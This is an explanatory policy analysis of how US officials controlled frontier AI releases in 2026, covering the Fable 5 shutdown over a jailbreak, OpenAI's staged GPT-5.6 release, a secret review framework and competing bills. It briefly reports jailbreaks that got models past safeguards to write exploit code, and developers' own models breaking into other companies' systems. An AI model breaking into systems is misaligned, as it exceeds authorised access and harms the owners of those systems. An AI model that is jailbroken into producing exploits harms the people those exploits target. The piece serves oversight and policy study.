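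Within days, users were also complaining that Fable 5 had got worse. Some said it restricted more coding tasks, as Anthropic had warned it would. Others said it refused basic biology questions. The new classifier is less likely to have caused those refusals, because it was aimed at cybersecurity and Fable 5 had used separate biology classifiers since its launch. People who had used the model for only three days in June may not have encountered the biology classifiers before.

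### Whether the pressure fixed a real weakness

One account of the settlement is that the government found a weakness and got it fixed. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* gave roughly this account, saying that the White House had imposed the restrictions because of a jailbreak "that is now addressed". The order of events supports it. Officials said they would lift the controls when Anthropic had dealt with their concerns, the company trained a classifier against the reported technique, and the controls ended. The weakness was real, if small, because Fable 5 had written exploit code that its safeguards were meant to block.

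Pressure probably sped up the repair. Anthropic insisted on 12 June that the finding was minor, and on 30 June it still called the behaviour "a borderline case" involving only routine defensive work. It therefore had little reason of its own to rush out a classifier that would annoy paying programmers.

*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) gives the opposing account, that Anthropic suffered under export controls that the Commerce Department, in the headline's words, "never explained". This is accurate about the public, because Lutnick gave diversion as his reason throughout but did not publish the evidence behind it. It goes too far if it means that Anthropic still did not understand the concern, because the company spent two weeks going through Amazon's report and evidence with officials.

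Even Anthropic's side described the government's motive cautiously after the settlement. A company source told Reuters that the new safeguard blocked a technique that Anthropic believed the government had seen as a jailbreak. The source added that the vulnerabilities the technique uncovered had been known and patched earlier. Anthropic officially said that the directive "came after" the government learned of Amazon's report, but did not say that the report caused it.

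Anthropic's cooperation also does not show that it had come to agree with the government. Bove (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had just filed for a stock market listing, and that investors would worry about a government able to turn off its models at will. A company in that position would accept an unnecessary classifier to end the dispute. Kahn suggested that Anthropic might have avoided the crisis with a different political communications strategy, which fits the officials' complaints about its attitude.

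The first account is right about the repair, but the repair does not justify the shutdown. Anthropic can update its classifiers while a model is running, so it could have trained the new classifier with Fable 5 still online. Taking the model down made sense only if officials had good reason to fear that the technique would lead to something worse than Amazon had reported. They may have had such a reason, but they did not make it public when they lifted the order, although they had less reason to keep it secret once the technique no longer worked.

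The settlement also could not undo the effect on customers. Kahn wrote that even a temporary shutdown had forced businesses to recognise that relying on American frontier models for anything essential might be unwise, at least without a fallback. He found this view especially common in Europe, but American companies were also talking more about models they could download and run themselves. The most capable of those were Chinese, so using them could hurt a company's reputation, and Washington might restrict them too. They would also be harder to protect with the kind of fix Anthropic had just made, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove its classifiers.

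## Government control of AI releases from July to December 2026

While Anthropic was still negotiating over Fable 5, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed without an order. Over the summer, agencies completed the review process that Trump had called for on 2 June but kept its terms secret. Members of Congress and Anthropic drafted laws that would change who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The June directive influenced some of this, but much of it had begun earlier or had other causes.

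### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

Citing security concerns, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The White House had earlier stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos Preview, but some organisations were already using that model.

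On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. It came in three versions: Sol, the most powerful, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also told employees in a memo that officials were approving access one customer at a time. OpenAI itself wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it had only sent officials a list. The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman wrote it for staff who had to carry out the plan.

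OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote in its launch post, quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the limits a short-term step and the surest way to a broad release within weeks. When Anthropic's models went offline, security experts had also said that defenders were being denied the best tools.

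The preview lasted 13 days. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported on 8 July that the Commerce Department had cleared the model for wide release, and OpenAI released it the next day (*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Axios, 2026). The delay was shorter than Fable 5's outage of almost three weeks, and less disruptive because nobody had yet built a product on GPT-5.6.

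It is unclear what "cleared" meant legally. OpenAI had accepted a request, so it needed no permission to end the preview. The June 2 order had also given Commerce only a consulting role in reviewing models, yet Commerce again cleared a model for release.

For officials, an informal request had advantages over an export control order. It could cover Americans as well as foreigners, so OpenAI did not have to check anyone's nationality. It also left customers with little to challenge in court. Legion LegalTech could sue over the directive Lutnick issued in June, but a company waiting for GPT-5.6 could have complained only about OpenAI's decision to delay it.

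OpenAI described its position as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted that position with Anthropic's. But OpenAI had just seen the government force its main rival's best models offline, and it must have known that refusing could have serious consequences. The directive therefore probably made the request harder to refuse. It is less likely to have prompted the request, since the White House was already controlling access to Mythos Preview in the spring and had planned for early government access in the June 2 order.

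### A review process with secret terms

On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had met their 1 August deadline for designing the voluntary review, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The next day officials met companies in Washington to go over it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Forlini's sources described the document as a draft, so officials may have been open to changes.

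Only companies that take part were to see the details. The main features known from the order and from press reports are these:

- **Models covered.** A classified benchmark of hacking ability determines which models qualify. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as applying to models whose developers keep their code private.
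- **Testers.** The National Security Agency (NSA) has a key role, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.
- **Length.** The government gets access for up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners.
- **Conditions of access.** Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) expected rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

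Leaving out open models makes the review easier to run but weakens it. A developer can't withdraw or repair weights that people have already downloaded, so a check before release matters more for an open model than for a hosted one like Fable 5.

It is also unclear whether any developer has refused to take part. The AI Now Institute named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies in the process, but in late August the NSA's deputy director did not say which ones were participating. A company could also attend a briefing and later decline to submit a particular model.

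Developers had given the government access to some models before the framework was ready. Google said on 21 July that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to officials before release. These cases show that large developers were cooperating, but not how long a review takes under the final terms or what happens when testers object.

The administration launched the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had ordered on 14 July, under the name GOLD EAGLE. It relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire on 30 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) quotes one senior official as saying that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension.

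### The lawsuit over the framework

In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, sent Freedom of Information Act requests to four sets of agencies and White House offices. It asked for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies, along with similar records on GOLD EAGLE. It sued on 1 September, after about three weeks in which it had received no documents.

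Its main legal point about secrecy was that Trump's order classified only the benchmarking method, leaving the rest of the framework unclassified, including the choice of trusted partners. Officials had already shown the unclassified parts to private companies, though the order did not require them to publish those parts. There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, since developers who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason does not apply to how a company appeals a result or who picks the first customers.

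Protect Democracy's brief wrongly said the June directive gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. That deadline reportedly came in the earlier phone call, and the directive took effect immediately.

Arthur Rothrock, the head of Legion LegalTech, supported the new case in a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed. He wrote that his business decisions depended on whether the government had reviewed a model and whether it could suspend that model "under criteria I cannot read". Legion had regained access to Fable 5 in July, so his complaint was now about possible future suspensions. A company choosing a model to build on would want to know both things even if the government never suspended another model.

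The government responded to the lawsuit quickly, but almost all of the 132 pages it had released by mid-September were blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two White House technology officials who had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement later that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, online by early November.

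Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that month. Because the terms of review were secret, outsiders had no published standard for judging whether a launch on schedule meant that testers had found nothing serious, that they had found something and Anthropic had fixed it, or that the review was too light to matter.

People on both the left and the right criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called it "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through rules that were secret and voluntary. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had seen the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out. This gives the big companies an advantage, but only a limited one over open-source developers if the framework exempts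 open models. It matters more for a small company that wants to sell a closed model and doesn't know what officials will ask for.

### Whether BIS used its power again

BIS could send another company an "is informed" letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and Kessler had told Congress in July that the bureau had tools for developers who avoided the voluntary path. These letters are confidential. The public learned of the June directive only because Anthropic had to explain why two popular models had disappeared. A company that got a letter before a launch could delay the launch without explaining why.

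When Protect Democracy went to court, it described the powers that the executive branch had asserted over AI models since June. It listed the directive to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI, but no second directive and no general export rule for models. Because the group had every reason to mention further directives, their absence is fair evidence that officials relied on requests through the summer, though it doesn't cover the autumn.

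Requests may have been enough, because once companies believe BIS could act within hours, officials can get most of what they want without sending a letter. They also avoid a lawsuit over whether using a model counts as an export. The June directive may therefore have had more effect after Lutnick withdrew it than its weak legal basis would suggest.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They circulated a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June and introduced the bill in July. It would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and safety practices for catastrophic risk, and the evaluators would have to meet standards and hold a licence.

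The Institute for Law & AI described the draft bill as the product of months of negotiation, which suggests that it did not begin as a reaction to the Fable 5 shutdown. Obernolte had struggled to find a Democrat willing to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos had persuaded her to join, so there is clearer evidence that Mythos influenced the bill than that the government's order did.

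Events after the shutdown gave Congress further reasons to act. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later confirmed three break-ins by its own models. In September, a researcher resigning from Anthropic warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the warning had startled some lawmakers into paying attention.

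Gold's sources thought the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was a different one that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing. The three were close to proposing it when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl story that Newsquawk (2026) relayed in the autumn. If that is right, Anthropic delayed a federal safety law while publicly asking for one, though the story doesn't include Anthropic's objections.

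### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

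Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer and its models periodically. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of one of these harms would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Because the deadline runs from the end of the assessment, a risk found early could go unreported for weeks.

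Commerce could not block the model on its own authority. It would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, complained that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

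If this test had applied in June, Fable 5 would almost certainly have stayed online. Commerce would have had to show that a technique for getting the model to repair code put more than 50 people or a billion dollars at imminent risk. Anthropic would have replied that weaker models could write the only exploit the researchers had obtained. The government's better argument was that a small gap might lead to a larger one, but it would have had difficulty showing that this risk was imminent.

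That result looks reasonable for Fable 5, but the word "imminent" would cause problems in more serious cases. Suppose testers found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The model would need to be blocked before an attacker got the instructions, but making the virus might take a year, so a judge could conclude that the harm wasn't imminent. The word would be less of a problem for cyberattacks, which can follow a jailbreak within days.

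Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter Transformer, thought Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's, but only the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thought the draft had better provisions on security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

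Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill reflected proposals the company had been making since June, but this is only partly convincing. The framework Anthropic published on 10 June would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies above certain levels of AI revenue or research spending, according to Quartz (2026), and would have let the government block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks. A register of evaluators who vouch for themselves is also much weaker than the government inspection of private testers that Dario Amodei had wanted.

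Anthropic's experience in June probably explains the court requirement. Hashim thought that a capricious government had targeted the company and that the draft was its attempt to protect itself. But Amodei had asked for safeguards against political favouritism two days before the directive, so the concern was not new. Anthropic seems to have changed how much blocking power it was willing to give up to get those safeguards.

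Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the response put the company on the defensive. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### Four ways to control a release

The directive, the GPT-5.6 request and the two bills differ most in who has to be persuaded before a model is held back.

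| | June directive | GPT-5.6 request | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof** | An "unacceptable risk" of foreign military use, with no facts given | Security concerns, with no set test | Assessments by licensed evaluators | A foreseeable, imminent risk above a set level of harm |
| **Notice to the developer** | A phone call hours earlier, then immediate effect | A request before launch | Contact with evaluators during the assessment | A court petition |
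| **Outside review** | Very limited, because Congress exempted export controls from most court review | None, since there was no order to review | Evaluators independent of the developer | A judge, without deference to officials |
| **Equal treatment** | One company | One company | Common rules for frontier developers | Common rules for frontier developers |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both do more than the directive did to establish the facts before a crisis. In June, officials had to judge Amazon's finding in about a day, with no outside assessment they could publish. A licensed evaluator who already knew the model could have told them how Fable 5 compared with GPT-5.5 and repeated Amazon's technique on harder code.

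Neither approach would protect developers much if BIS kept its power to send export control letters. Officials who expected to lose in court could send a letter instead and describe the danger as foreign military use. A law meant to replace the June method would have to define when BIS may restrict access to a hosted model, or bar it from doing so.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Obernolte will be in the minority, and Thune will no longer be Senate majority leader. The Senate bill will lose some of its advantage, because much of its promise came from the majority leader's support.

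The new majority will probably want stricter rules than Anthropic's draft. It may also resist overriding state laws, judging by how long Obernolte took to find a Democratic partner. But a bill still needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, so the elections improved the chances of Congress passing a strong bill more than the chances of one becoming law.

The House can investigate without the president's signature. Before the vote, House Democrats were planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to Politico reporting cited by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Ted Lieu, one of the two members leading the push, had also signed the June letter asking Lutnick for the evidence behind the directive. Such a committee could subpoena that evidence and the text of the review framework, although the administration could resist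 and take the dispute to court.

### Fast discretion or published rules

The best argument for a fast, flexible power is that a dangerous finding can become more serious before a court or an agency finishes its work. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 became more serious before the launch. A rule written in advance might also fail to cover the danger that occurs. Few people drafting AI laws in spring 2026 would have planned for developers' own models breaking into other companies that summer.

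Flexibility also makes thresholds easier to update. A test based on hacking skill or computing power can be out of date within a year, and Congress is slow to amend laws. Hashim's complaint that Commerce could never set standards under Anthropic's draft is partly an argument for official discretion. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

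But officials used their discretion in June with almost no check on whether they were right. Nobody outside the government could test its evidence, and the department did not publish any when it reversed the order 18 days later. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that rules known to only a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption" and for mistakes that openness could prevent. There is no good evidence that corruption played a part in the Anthropic order. The risk of mistakes is clearer, since OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5 after UK AISI had completely broken the model's safeguards.

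Secrecy causes problems even when officials decide well. California legislators had to work on AI standards without having seen the federal framework, as Protect Democracy told the court, and allied governments did not know whether they could become trusted partners. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, similarly argues for verifiable evidence over faith in institutions. A favourable review that nobody can examine does little to help a hospital or bank decide whether to rely on a model.

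Congress could include an emergency power in published rules. Officials could suspend a model immediately for a few days if they gave the developer written reasons, but they would need a judge's approval for anything longer. Officials would still make mistakes, but a mistaken suspension would expire unless a judge extended it, whereas the June suspension ended only when the people who had ordered it were satisfied.

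Under that compromise, a few days may be too short to test a hard case properly, and judges might approve extensions whenever officials cite national security. The compromise would work better if independent evaluators already had access to the model and the government had published how it measures a serious jailbreak. The secret framework may contain such a measure, but developers outside the process can't prepare for it and Congress can't write it into law.
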